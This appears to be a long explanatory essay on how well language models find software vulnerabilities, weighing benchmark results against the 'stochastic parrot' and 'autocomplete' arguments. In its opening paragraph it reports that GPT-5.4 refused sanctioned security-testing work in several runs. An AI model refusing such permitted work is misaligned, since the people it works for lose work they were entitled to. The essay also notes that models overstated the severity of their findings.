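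Recall can be far lower when a model has no source code. Dahiya and colleagues built five web applications with 118 known flaws and had general-purpose models test them from outside. The models found 4% to 8% of the flaws, or 10% to 19% when they could also use standard security tools. The models were from early 2026 or before. GPT-5.4 refused to do the work in two or three out of five runs, which lowers recall without showing a lack of skill.

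### Different models find different flaws

In November 2026 the security company Echo published a test of three models on three widely used open-source projects. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that all three models used the same harness and searched the same version of the code. They produced 446 findings. After Echo removed repeats, false reports, documented behaviour and problems that no attacker could reach, 121 distinct issues remained:

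- All three models found 1.
- Two models found 20.
- Only one model found each of the other 100.

Mythos 5.1 produced the most findings that passed Echo's checks, but GPT-5.6 Sol found more on one project, and GLM-5.3 found some issues that the other two missed. The search cost $303 with Mythos 5.1, $30 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 with GLM-5.3.

Echo is a vendor, and its co-founder concluded from the test that companies need continuous fixes for thousands of software components. Echo hasn't named the three projects because their maintainers are still dealing with the reports, so outsiders can't check the result yet.

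Some of the disagreement may also be chance. GLM-5.3's two runs in the harness study overlapped by only 51%, although the model and the code were the same, so two different models would disagree even if they were equally good at finding every kind of flaw. Only 14% of the security flaws in that study were found by just one model, but its 24 combinations gave a second model many more chances to find each one.

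Still, only one issue out of 121 was shared, so any comparison with people depends on whether "the model" means one model or all three together. A professional could find more flaws than any one of the three models but far fewer than all three combined. On the university network, most flaws were likewise each found by only one or two people, so a team of professionals also finds much more than its best member.

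Echo's models also overrated the severity of their findings. They rated 45% of the 121 issues high or critical, but only 26% kept such a rating after testing. In one case, GLM-5.3 rated an issue critical, Mythos 5.1 rated it high, and GPT-5.6 Sol classified it as documented behaviour. Echo finally rated it low.

Maintainers also told Galea Curmi and Wilde that the models' ratings were usually too high. They explain that a model sees only the source code, while users may run the software behind other protections, such as a network that blocks outsiders. Maintainers may also have knowingly accepted a risk. This probably explains part of the gap between Anthropic's count of valid findings and the much smaller share that curl's developers accepted as vulnerabilities.

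### Where people may still lead

XBOW and the head of HackerOne have both suggested that people still do some of this work better. Specialists say people keep an advantage with flaws in a program's design, broken business rules and hardware. The evidence is mostly opinion, much of it from companies that employ or pay human hackers.

The best data is on flaws in business rules, like the one in the invoice example. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* tested models on this type of flaw. Anthropic's Mythos was right in 80% of its reports but found only 13.9% of the flaws. GPT-5.6 Terra was right in 83.3% and found 29.4%. Opus 5 found 38.2% but still missed most of them. Semgrep sells a code scanner, so it has a reason to show that models alone are not enough.

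Those are low recall rates, but people may not do any better. When Braz and colleagues warned reviewers that a program contained a vulnerability, only 32% of them noticed the unchecked number, which also broke a rule without causing a crash. The code and the flaws were different, so the two results can't be compared directly. But they give no reason to think the average programmer is better than the best models at finding violations of business rules, though an expert who knows the application well might be.

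A test by Anthropic shows how much it helps to know the rule that a bug breaks. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with the software's implicit rules. According to Pogorelec's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), the researchers chose 21 known logic bugs, nine of them in SQLite, and gave the model the code from before each repair. The model had three runs per bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each. It succeeded if any input produced different results in the old and repaired versions.

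Given only the code, Mythos 5 found 11 of the 21 flaws when it reviewed the code as an agent. When the researchers also told it which rule the code was supposed to follow, it found 20. It therefore had more trouble working out what the program should do than checking whether the program did it.

Although a model with 1,000 inputs per run might occasionally succeed by luck, luck probably explains little, because when the model helped a fuzzer instead, the fuzzer found none of the bugs without the rule and only one with it.

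People who work on a program often know its rules without having to infer them. For example, a shop's employees know that customers should see only their own invoices. This gives them an advantage over an outside model, as it would over an outside expert, but they can remove it by writing the rule down for the model.

Newer models are also better at inferring the rules. Given only the code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Not all of these bugs were security vulnerabilities, and no people took the test for comparison.

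Nobody knows what share of design flaws either people or models find. Models have found at least some, such as the trusted part of Firefox that opened images from a less trusted part, and the mechanism in Chrome's JavaScript engine that failed to block unsafe settings. These few examples don't show how many such flaws the models miss.

There is even less evidence on hardware. Irregular's test, in which GPT-6 Astra solved none of the elite challenges, covered both hardware and software, but the success rates by difficulty don't show how the model did on hardware alone. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic's researchers have since found a previously unknown bug in Caliptra, a security component built into chips. One find shows that models can contribute in this area, but not whether they are better than hardware specialists.

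People have a clearer advantage in judging how much a flaw matters, because they can know how an organization uses the software and what else protects it. Echo still corrected many of the models' inflated ratings with automatic tests, which confirmed as high 31 of the 55 issues that models had rated high or critical. Such tests can show that an attack works, but not whether anyone runs the program in a way that would expose it to that attack.

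## What "stochastic parrot" and "autocomplete" claim

"Stochastic parrot" describes how a language model produces text, not how well it does tasks such as finding vulnerabilities. Good results at finding them count against the description only if a stochastic parrot should have done worse. People disagree about whether it should have, partly because they use the phrase for at least four different claims.

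### The 2021 passage

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a paper about the risks of building ever larger language models. Its main topics are the energy used in training, the prejudices in text from the web, and the harm that follows when people trust fluent text that nobody is accountable for. The best-known model it discusses is OpenAI's GPT-3, which continued whatever text a user typed in but did not open files or run programs.

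"Stochastic" means governed by probability. *In defense of stochastic parrots*, an essay by a supporter of the phrase, explains the word with poker, where any single hand is random but each kind of hand turns up with a definite frequency over many deals. A language model's choice of the next word is random in the same way.

The passage that introduces the phrase makes four separate assertions about text from a language model:

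- There is no communicative intent behind it. A person writes because they want to tell somebody something, and a model does not.
- It is not based on any model of the world, meaning a representation of how things are or how they work.
- It is not based on any model of the reader's state of mind.
- It comes from "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" seen in training, using probabilities of how they combine, "without any reference to meaning".

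Bender and colleagues support the first three claims by saying that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, and that the machine cannot do that either. This is a reason to doubt that a language model intends anything or pictures its reader, but a poor reason to deny that it has a model of the world, because a network might learn how something works without sharing a thought with anyone. The paper's case against a world model relies on an earlier argument by Bender and Alexander Koller that training text is only form and gives no access to meaning.

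Whether a language model has intent or a reader in mind hardly matters for finding vulnerabilities. If it suggests typing in a name of 200 letters and the program crashes, the flaw is real whether or not the model meant to tell anyone about it. Having a model of the world matters a great deal, because what a program does when it runs is part of the world. A searcher who can work out what the program will do should find flaws that one who only recognizes suspicious phrases would miss.

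Eryk Salvaggio, an artist who writes about AI and generally defends the paper, went through the passage line by line in October 2026. He points out that the three denials concern only what the text is based on, not everything inside the system (Salvaggio, 2026). He allows that a language model may contain a model of "its own world", a closed system built from the way people write, which is still different from the state of the actual world.

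Salvaggio applies this to a chatbot that can look up a train timetable. The chatbot becomes more useful because it can now confirm that a train has left. But it receives that information as text and responds with more text, so he thinks little has changed with respect to meaning. The same argument applies to an agent that runs a program and gets back a sanitizer's report.

He finds the paper's denial about the reader the hardest to accept. Companies have people rate a model's answers and then train the model towards the answers people liked, so a whole industry has adjusted the text to an imagined reader. He also raises an easy objection to the paper's reason. The training data is full of people sharing thoughts with one another, because much of the web consists of such exchanges. He answers that the data preserves the form of those exchanges but not the intent behind them.

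That answer works for intent but less well for programs, because a program's text determines what the program does. A reader can work out that 200 letters will not fit into a space for 64 without knowing what the programmer intended.

### Four uses of the phrase

Five years of argument have stretched the phrase well beyond this passage. People now use it as:

- a description of how a model produces text, by giving each possible next word a probability and picking one
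- a thesis about meaning, that the model does not understand what it writes, however good the writing is
- a prediction that some tasks need understanding, so language models will fail at them
- a charge of copying, that the model only repeats what was in its training data

Almost everyone accepts the literal description, that a language model writes one word at a time. A model does this even when it reports a flaw in Firefox, so finding more flaws could not disprove the description.

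The thesis about meaning is closest to what Bender usually stresses. WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us* quotes her calling the phrase "a way to make vivid the notion that these systems are not understanding". A model could find every flaw in Firefox and still not understand, if understanding requires something other than good performance.

The phrase matters in arguments about capability because people use it to predict what language models can do. In late 2025, the writer Dan Kagan-Kans complained that many people on the political left treated it as having settled what AI can do, now and in future. Salvaggio's *On Flocks* (2026) quotes his concession that "AI-as-autocomplete was maybe a defensible position" in 2023, when chatbots were closer to toys. Thousands of confirmed flaws are clear evidence against any prediction that language models could not find them.

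The charge of copying comes from the everyday meaning of "parrot". Bender and colleagues define a stochastic parrot as a system that stitches pieces of text together, which normally produces text that nobody has written before. They discuss copying as a separate risk, citing research in which people extracted personal details from a model's training data and larger models were more susceptible than smaller ones. A model that finds an unreported flaw can hardly have copied a published report of it, though it may have seen the same mistake in another program.

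An argument for one of these claims is not enough to establish another. It is easy to show that a model picks words by probability, but it takes a further argument to conclude that the model will never find a serious flaw in an operating system.

### What the authors say in 2026

In a May post, *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender (2026) returns to the phrase to answer common misreadings. She says it is a description, not an empirical hypothesis, so no result can disprove it. She adds that "stochastic" already allows for new combinations, so the fact that models write sentences nobody has written before does not count against it. She also says she does not rank models by ability.

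Bender has pressed the last point on people who share most of her views. When Salvaggio opened an essay with the words "AI technology is advancing", she asked him how he was measuring that "given the state of evaluations", according to *On Flocks*. The question is reasonable for AI in general, but measuring progress on a single task doesn't require a general scale. Given only the code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of Anthropic's 21 logic bugs and Mythos 5.2 found 15.

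Bender would also object to saying that a model "found" anything. *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026) recommends describing systems by what people build or use them to do, and treating people as the ones who act.

This advice fits Otto, the reporter who used two free models, because he chose the goal and carried out the steps. It fits less well when an agent searches thousands of files and a person sees only the reports.

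Margaret Mitchell, another of the paper's authors, wrote in a 2026 post that the phrase refers to language models, not to "AI" systems that have other parts. An agent that searches for flaws is such a system, since it combines a model with a harness and often a sanitizer. On her reading, the agent's success is weak evidence about whether the model inside is a stochastic parrot.

The other parts of the system do affect the results. On the university network, GPT-5 scored almost three times as much in one harness as in another. But those parts don't explain all the differences in performance. When Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 and then Mythos Preview on the same open-source projects, the number of crashes about doubled because of something in the newer model.

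Salvaggio goes further than Mitchell in separating the phrase from claims about ability. In *On Flocks*, he writes that it "was not an indictment of what the system could do" and was meant to help people judge what they can infer from a system's output. He argues that serious criticism never depended on the models being useless, because it is about labour, waste and lost accountability, but he concedes that some "lazy critique" does.

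In *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, Ray and Guest (2026) reject both those who use "stochastic parrot" to counter hype and those who soften their criticism whenever the models improve. They say the issue is "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost". Vulnerability research illustrates the second half of that question. The curl project stopped accepting some private reports because there were too many to read, so making vulnerabilities easier to search for left some of the work to the people who maintain the software.

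The first half is harder to separate from results. Ray and Guest contrast statistical pattern-matching with the "iterative, grounded processes" that they say make up thinking. An agent that guesses, runs the program and revises its guess is at least working iteratively. Whether its work is grounded is part of the dispute, but evidence can bear on whether a description of how the agent works is correct.

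### Does "no model of the world" make a prediction?

Bender claims that no result can disprove the phrase "stochastic parrot," and she is right about the part of the phrase that describes how people built the models. Developers trained them to predict text, and they produce text by probability.

"No model of the world" is a different kind of claim because it concerns what the network learned. Nobody wrote the network's weights by hand, so its design doesn't show whether it has learned to represent what a program does when it runs. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay by a critic of the phrase, says one version of the parrot argument can be true only if models have no meaningful internal states or world models. It calls that version a fair description of language models from around 2010, which worked from short sequences of words.

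In the 2021 paper, Bender and colleagues treat whether models understand language as a question that tests can settle. They write that no language understanding is taking place, "as can be shown by careful manipulation of the test data". For example, suppose the right answers in a reading test happen to contain the word "not" more often than the wrong ones. A model could score well by looking for "not". If researchers rewrite the test so that the clue is useless and the score collapses, the model was relying on the clue.

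But if a collapse is evidence against understanding, a score that holds up has to be some evidence for it. This follows from the rules of probability. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a model does or does not have a working representation of what programs do. They expect a model with one to find a certain difficult flaw 60% of the time, and a model without one to find it 20% of the time. If the model finds the flaw, the probability that it has no such representation falls from 50% to

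(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 25%

If it fails, the probability rises to about 67%. Nobody can consistently count the failures and ignore the successes.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the 20%. A sceptic may reply that matching patterns is enough to find such flaws, so a language model without any representation of the program would also succeed 60% of the time, not 20%. Finding the flaw would then be no evidence that the model has such a representation. This position is consistent, but a sceptic who takes it gives up the idea that lacking a model of the world limits what a language model can do here.

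Bender and colleagues also write that language models succeed only in tasks that "can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". This is a testable prediction only if someone specifies those tasks beforehand. Otherwise, people can decide that any task a model manages was a matter of form, so the claim can never be wrong and doesn't predict what models can do.

Bender does set out expectations in a more recent encyclopedia article, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where she writes that the performance of language technology is often limited because it has no general model of the world to reason with. Her example is a sentence about police who refuse protesters a permit because "they" feared violence. A French translator has to know who "they" are to choose the right pronoun. With "feared", "they" are the police, but with "advocated", they are the protesters. Bender says patterns in text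 can give the right answer much of the time, but the general case requires knowledge of the world.

Code has similar cases, such as the copied name that is harmless because another part of the program has already rejected long names. A searcher who only recognizes risky-looking copies will report it anyway. If Bender's ceiling exists here, language models should report false flaws and miss real ones when the danger depends on a distant part of the program.

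The same article offers an "alternative hypothesis" to the claim that models reason: the system repeatedly outputs likely next words, and people misread the result as reasoning. Bender calls for severe testing of such systems. She says in her May post that "stochastic parrot" is not a hypothesis, but her article calls a closely related claim one.

At least one of Bender's statements implies a fairly definite prediction. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'* quotes a November 2024 lecture in which she said of correct output that it "is just by chance" and compared a chatbot to a Magic 8 ball, a toy that gives random answers. If that were true of vulnerability reports, nearly all of them would be false, since most code has no flaw. But in Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, about two thirds of even the least precise model's reports were confirmed, which is too many for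 chance to explain.

Bender may have meant the weaker claim that nothing in a model's training ties its output to the truth, so true statements are a by-product. This is a fair point about a model trained only to predict text, but less fair once developers also reward answers that pass a check.

Bender's argument about form and meaning is harder to refute with examples of good model output. In slides for a medical audience, Bender illustrated it with a failed reply from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. A good reply from a newer model would weaken that example but not the argument, which doesn't claim that the replies must be bad.

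*polly wants a better argument* calls the core "stochastic parrot" claim "either irrelevant or completely wrong". That is too harsh on the thesis about meaning, which people can care about for its own sake. But it is nearly right about the question of what models can do, because a claim that fits every possible result gives no reason to expect models to fail.

### The autocomplete argument, step by step

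"Autocomplete" is the feature on a phone that suggests the next word of a message. People who call language models autocomplete usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. Developers trained the model to predict the next word.
2. So predicting the next word is all it does.
3. So it can only continue familiar patterns.
4. So it cannot analyse unfamiliar code.

Few people state the whole argument, and someone can accept its early steps without accepting its conclusion. Bender has defended the early steps. She says in her lecture slides, *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot* (Bender, 2024), that a language model "learns" only what is likely to come next.

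The training premise is true but incomplete. *not just anything*, an essay that summarizes an argument by the journalist Kelsey Piper, describes how a model with no further training continues the text it is given instead of answering like an assistant. The models that search for flaws have all been through post-training, some of which rewards results.

Suppose a model is reviewing the program that asks for a name. Most people commenting on code like this might write that it looks fine, so a model trained only to predict human text would tend to write that too. Suppose developers then train the model with reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. If checking the length of the input often led to success, the model becomes more likely to write "check the length", even if people rarely wrote it. Its probabilities are then no longer just estimates of what a person would write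 next.

Sceptics reply that post-training changes little. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Alexander (2026) reports that commenters on Piper's article called it "just extra layers" on a machine that basically runs on next-word prediction. They are right that the model still produces one word after another. They could also argue that rewards may only strengthen habits the model already had from its training text. Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for security, which gives them some support, but the company credits the model's security abilities to general gains in code and reasoning, which post-training can improve.

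Scott Alexander mainly attacks the step from how a model is trained to the claim that prediction is "all it does". He says this confuses the goal that shaped a system with the way the system works. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but someone solving a maths problem is not thinking about either. Alexander argues that training for prediction can likewise produce machinery that does not look like prediction at all.

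His main example comes from research at Anthropic on how Claude predicts where a line of text will end. To do this, the model has to track how many characters the line already has. It represents the count as a position on a curve that winds through six dimensions, and compares it with the length of the line by a kind of rotation. Using a separate internal signal for each position might take a hundred signals, and a single signal that grows with the count would be too imprecise.

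So training on a plain prediction task produced a counting mechanism that nobody had designed. This is good evidence that the training goal does not determine the mechanism a network learns. It is much weaker evidence that networks learn models of the world, because a character count is a fact about text. Alexander writes only that the inside of a model "probably" looks like a world model in the abstract.

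*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* explains why training a model to predict text might still lead it to represent what the text describes. A crude predictor trained on doctors' case histories learns that "cough" and "fever" often occur together. To predict what happened to each patient more accurately, it eventually has to represent the disease. The same reasoning applies to a program followed by its output, since the surest way to predict the output is to work out what the program does. But a network may get quite accurate by accumulating shallow rules, so experiments are needed to find out how far a real one has gone beyond them.

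Alexander also argues that human brains learn largely by predicting what their senses will report next, so people are predictors too. OpenAI's Sam Altman made the point more briefly in 2022 when he tweeted "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". Bender answers that people have always described the brain in terms of the technology of their day, from hydraulic machinery to telephone wiring, and that the computer is just the latest comparison. That is a good reason for caution about the brain, but it doesn't justify inferring how a model works from how it was trained, because the line-counting example doesn't involve brains.

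A chess program outputs only moves, but that doesn't limit how much it calculates to choose each one. The sceptic's objection that a language model outputs only words therefore doesn't show that it calculates little. A more technical version of the objection is that a model performs a fixed amount of computation for each word, so it should fail at problems that need more steps. Carlini (2025) answers in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* that a model can write out intermediate steps and build on them, so a long problem gets more computation than a short one.

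### Familiar patterns and unfamiliar code

The claim that models "can only continue familiar patterns" is false if a pattern is a sequence of words from the training data, and Bender herself says that "stochastic parrot" allows for new combinations. If a pattern is any regularity, the claim rules out almost nothing, because the rules human experts rely on, such as "check that the data fits the space", are regularities too.

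Carlini mentions a result that lies between these extremes. Researchers trained models on chess games between low-skilled players, and the models played better than anyone in those games. Sceptics can answer that the good moves were in the data and the models averaged out the players' mistakes. Even so, someone who assumed the models could only repeat what they saw would have underestimated how well they played.

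The last step of the argument may be the weakest. A security writer whom Willison quotes says that "vulnerabilities are found by pattern-matching bug classes" and by working out whether an attacker can reach the flaw. Most flaws repeat old mistakes in new places. For example, the unchecked copy has its own entry in MITRE's catalogue, and new programs can still contain it. If this writer is right, a searcher limited to familiar patterns could still find many flaws in code that no one has seen before.

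A sceptic could welcome this explanation because it accounts for the results without crediting the models with any understanding. But it keeps the "stochastic parrot" description only by giving up the prediction that went with it. It also covers only half of the quotation, because working out whether an attacker can reach a flaw requires following values through a particular program, and recognising the pattern is not enough to do that.

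The last step is weaker still for agents, because they do not have to rely on what they learned in training. An agent can try the long name and read the sanitizer's report, which contains facts about this program that appear in no training data. A sceptic can reply, as with the train timetable, that the report is more text and the model responds with more text. That may be a good defence of the thesis about meaning, but it does not support the claim that a model cannot analyse unfamiliar code, since the agent gets the information either way.

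Big Sleep, which uses a language model, and Fuzzilli, a fuzzer, found similar numbers of vulnerabilities in new code from Chrome, but many of them were different. Both make guesses and get the same kind of feedback from tools, so the model's guesses were not just a slower form of fuzzing. This counts against the view that the tools find the vulnerabilities and the model only makes guesses.

The conclusion of the autocomplete argument is false, at least if "analyse" means finding real flaws. Big Sleep searched code that was weeks or days old, and Galea Curmi and Wilde used a program whose flaws were not public. At least one step in the argument must therefore be wrong, but the results alone do not identify which. The models may do much more than continue familiar patterns, or familiar patterns may be much more useful in unfamiliar code than people expected. Only the first explanation would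 count against "no model of the world".

### Carlini's change of mind

Nicholas Carlini once accepted a version of this argument. Until about 2021, he regarded language models as "fun toys" with no practical use. He was fairly certain that next-word prediction would not lead a model to build an internal model of the world, and that the model would therefore "cap out at just being some simple statistical next token predictor". In March 2025, he looked back on his old talks and wrote that he had been wrong and had changed his mind.

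He withdrew his forecast of what the models could do, because they had become far more powerful than he expected and were useful in his own work. He had argued that their ability would be limited because they had no model of the world. Their greater ability could mean either that they do have such a model or that they never needed one, and he did not say outright which he believed.

He also thought the choice mattered little. He wrote that nobody asks whether Stockfish, the strongest chess program, "understands" chess, and that only its play matters. That is a sensible attitude for someone who wants bugs fixed, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement with Bender, because she is asking about understanding.

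Carlini published this essay a week before he joined Anthropic, which sells language models, and he disclosed the move in the essay. The job may have given him a reason to promote the technology, but he also wrote that progress might stall within a year or two. The essay appeared about a year before the wave of vulnerability discoveries in 2026, so they did not cause his change of mind.

He advised sceptics to write down the least impressive result that would make them reconsider, and to look at the note again in a year or two. This guards against a habit described in a March 2026 paper, which says, in a passage that the mathematician Thomas Kahle posted, that the parrot view risks becoming a "god of the gaps" philosophy that retreats to whatever machines cannot do yet. Bender can fairly say that her thesis about meaning never depended on such a gap. But anyone who uses "stochastic parrot"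 to predict failure should be able to name a kind of flaw that recombining familiar patterns would not uncover.

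## Recall, pattern matching or reasoning about code

A language model that reports a real flaw may have read about that flaw before, recognized a familiar kind of mistake, or worked out what the program does. The "autocomplete" argument allows for the first two, but not for working out what an unfamiliar program does. Counting the flaws that models find can't show which of these happened, so researchers have changed code in controlled ways to see whether the models' answers change with it. Some have also looked inside the models for signs of how they reach their answers.

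### Three accounts of a find

In the program that asks for a name, a model could come to report the unchecked copy in three ways:

- Recall: the training text included a report of this flaw in this program, and the model repeats it.
- Pattern matching: the training text included many unchecked copies that people had called dangerous, and this one looks like them.
- Reasoning about the code: the model works out that a name of 200 letters would reach the copy, and that the last 136 letters would land outside the reserved space.

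Each account predicts different results when someone changes the code:

| | Recall | Pattern matching | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw that nobody has reported | Misses it | Finds it if it looks familiar | Can find it |
| The same code after a repair | Probably still reports the flaw | Reports it if the code still looks risky | Reports no flaw |
| The flawed code with new names and layout | May no longer recognize it | Depends on how much the look has changed | Still finds it |

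These accounts overlap. A pattern can be simple, such as "this line copies text", or more detailed, such as "this line copies text, and nothing on the way to it limits the length". Anyone who applies the detailed pattern has to follow the text through the program, which is most of what reasoning would involve. Reasoning also depends on general rules learned earlier, such as that a number wraps around when it gets too large for the space that stores it. A report about one program also teaches a reader what to look for in others.

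Human experts use recall, pattern matching and reasoning. *Can Large Language Models Identify And Reason About Security Vulnerabilities?* summarizes earlier studies in which experts pick out a risky line, such as one that copies a user's input, and then check in detail whether any input could overflow the space set aside for it. Picking out the line is mostly pattern matching, and the detailed check is reasoning. Experts also use recall when they look for repeats of flaws they have read about, much as Google asked Big Sleep to look for problems related to recent changes in SQLite.

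Experts also match patterns, so evidence that a model does this doesn't set it apart from them. The relevant test is how well the model does when the pattern alone gives the wrong answer.

### Can a model have memorized a zero-day?

Carlini and colleagues tested Mythos Preview on previously unknown flaws (zero-days) partly to rule out memory. A model that finds an already public flaw may be remembering the answer. Nobody has written about an unknown flaw, so the researchers conclude that "a model's discovery of a zero-day must be genuine".

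This is a good argument against recall of the flaw itself, though not quite a complete one, because somebody may have described a flaw on a forum without the program's maintainers knowing. That might explain an occasional find, but it could hardly explain thousands.

The argument doesn't rule out recall of something similar. Programmers copy code from one project to another, so a model's training data may include a description of the same mistake in a copy that somebody has since repaired. The data may also cover the same kind of mistake in unrelated programs. Public code archives keep old versions next to the repaired ones, so a model can learn from many examples of mistakes and their corrections.

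An unknown flaw can also occur in very familiar code. Schneier on Security points out that language models do best on material that resembles their training data, such as widely used open-source software. Most published finds come from that kind of software, so they may overstate how well the models would do on a company's private code.

A more basic problem with testing models on known flaws is that the answers may be in the training data. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024. They judged that test material had leaked into the training data in 20 of the papers and had probably leaked in another 27, which together make up 65% of the total. When they added a fifth of the test material to a small model's training data, its score rose by 0.08 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

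They then checked for memorization directly, using PrimeVul, a well-known collection of real flaws from C and C++ projects. They gave seven models the first half of each of 100 functions and 100 notes in which programmers had described their changes. No model could complete any of them, even approximately. Those models are therefore unlikely to have memorized PrimeVul, though a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it. The seven included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are much less capable than the models that made the 2026 discoveries.

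If recall were the main source of skill, models that remember more facts about security should also be better at judging software. *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues, 2025) tested five fairly small models using Bloom's taxonomy, a scale teachers use to rank tasks from remembering facts up to evaluating and creating. At the bottom of the scale, the models answered multiple-choice questions reworded to make memorized answers less useful. Near the top, they assessed the threats to 26 web applications.

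The paper concludes that the models were good at remembering and much worse at evaluating and creating. Llama 3.1 fits that description, since it answered about three quarters of the factual questions correctly but scored under 50 out of 100 on the web applications. GPT-5-Mini is an exception, and was the only one of the five to stay above the researchers' strictest threshold at every level. It remembered about as many facts as Gemini 2.5 Flash but scored 93 on the web applications, while Gemini scored 69 or 87, depending on a setting that controls how random its answers are. So something other than memory for facts separated the two. The scores are approximate, because people graded the written answers and agreed only moderately in a trial round.

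### The flaw in FFmpeg

Mythos Preview's most instructive find for this question may be the 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg that Carlini and colleagues describe. To decode one common video format, FFmpeg divides each frame into small blocks and groups them into slices. A table records which slice each block belongs to. Each entry has 16 bits, so it can hold any number from 0 to 65,535, and FFmpeg uses 65,535 to mean that the block belongs to no slice.

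A separate counter numbers the slices, and it can go far beyond 65,535. Ordinary video has only a handful of slices per frame, so the counter never reaches that number. But if a frame had enough slices, one of them would be numbered 65,535. FFmpeg would then mistake an unowned entry for part of that slice and write outside the memory it had reserved.

Neither line of code is wrong alone. Programmers often mark empty entries with a special value, and they often let a counter run without a limit. The mistake dates from 2003, and a reorganization of the code in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily exploit it.

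They also write that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed the flaw, which they see as a sign of a "qualitative difference" between language models and older methods. The fuzzers' failure is weak evidence for that, because a fuzzer that varies ordinary videos is very unlikely to produce a frame with tens of thousands of slices, so it could miss a flaw that is fairly plain to a careful reader. The human reviewers' failure is better evidence, although nobody knows how many of them read both pieces of code with security in mind.

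The model is very unlikely to have recalled this flaw, since no report of it is known, but it quite possibly recalled something similar. In November 2024, Google had published an account of a flaw Big Sleep found in SQLite, which also involved a special value in a field that otherwise held ordinary numbers. SQLite's code mishandled the special value, while in FFmpeg an ordinary number could turn into the special value. Still, a model that had learned from the SQLite case might well check special values in other code.

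Pattern matching could also raise the suspicion without any one similar case, because programmers have long known that storing a number in a space too small for it causes bugs. But C programs are full of large counters and small table entries, and most of those combinations are harmless because the number never gets big enough. To tell that this one is dangerous, a searcher has to establish facts about FFmpeg that no general pattern contains: nothing limits the counter, a single frame may contain that many slices, and a match leads the program to treat a nonexistent block as a real neighbour.

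Testing this suspicion took at least a little reasoning about the program. A random video would not have done it, so someone had to work out what kind of frame would make the two numbers match. The model might still have found the flaw by trying enough familiar suspicions and using the sanitizer to check them, without first establishing that any of them was right. It made several hundred runs over FFmpeg's code and could test its guesses by running the program.

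The most plausible explanation is that a familiar pattern led the model to the table and some reasoning about FFmpeg showed why the table mattered. We can't tell from one success how much each contributed. Carlini and colleagues explain how the flaw works but don't explain what led the model to it.

### Flawed and repaired versions of the same code

Researchers can test a model on a function as it was before and after a repair. The two versions are nearly identical, but only the earlier one has the flaw, so a model that judges by general appearance will tend to give both the same answer.

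Early models did badly. In December 2023, Ullah and colleagues tested eight of them, including GPT-4, on 228 pieces of code. All eight often called repaired code vulnerable. They also failed on real flaws from after their training data ended, as one would expect if their successes had depended on recall. On the PrimeVul benchmark the following year, a model got credit only if it flagged the flawed function and cleared the repaired one. GPT-4 did this for 12.9% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each function.

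One might expect the models of 2026 to do far better. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, ran seven newer models on six collections of pairs, and the models got between 6% and 25% of the pairs right. On PrimeVul's own pairs, the range was 7% to 18%. These are the results for five of the models on the largest collection:

| Model | Both right | Flagged both | Cleared both | Both wrong |
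|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% |

The models score below the coin because they usually give both versions the same answer. Suppose a model flags every function with probability p, whatever the function contains. It will flag the flawed version and clear the repaired one with probability

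p × (1 − p)

and it will do the exact opposite just as often. The difference between "both right" and "both wrong" therefore measures how much the answers depend on the repair. For Opus 4.8 it is about 16 percentage points, and for GPT-5.2 about 9. Cichoń and Dmitruk also tested 61 smaller models, and for 37 of all 68 they could not distinguish the difference from zero.

They conclude that the text common to both versions determines the answers, as we would expect from pattern matching. This seems right for most of the small models but is too strong for the leading ones. When Opus 4.8 gave the two versions different answers, it correctly judged the repaired version safer in 177 of 196 cases (90%). If the repair had no effect on its answers, it would have been right in about half. So Opus 4.8 can often tell which version is safer, but the repair seldom changes its verdict.

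Some of the low scores also result from flaws in the test. The models saw each function in isolation, as in Dahiya and colleagues' test. A model that flags a repaired function is marked wrong, even if the function contains a second flaw. No people took the test, so nobody knows what a good score would be.

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, gave ten models from 2025 or earlier more of the surrounding code, including the functions that call the one in question. None of the models got even 30% of the pairs right when the explanation also had to be correct, so missing context is unlikely to be the whole reason for the low scores.

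The results are hard to reconcile with how the same families of models perform in practice. All 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 reported in Firefox were real, yet the newer Opus 4.8 gets fewer than one in five pairs right. The likely explanation is that the Firefox agent could test whether a suspected bug was real, while the paired test records only the model's verdict on a piece of text.

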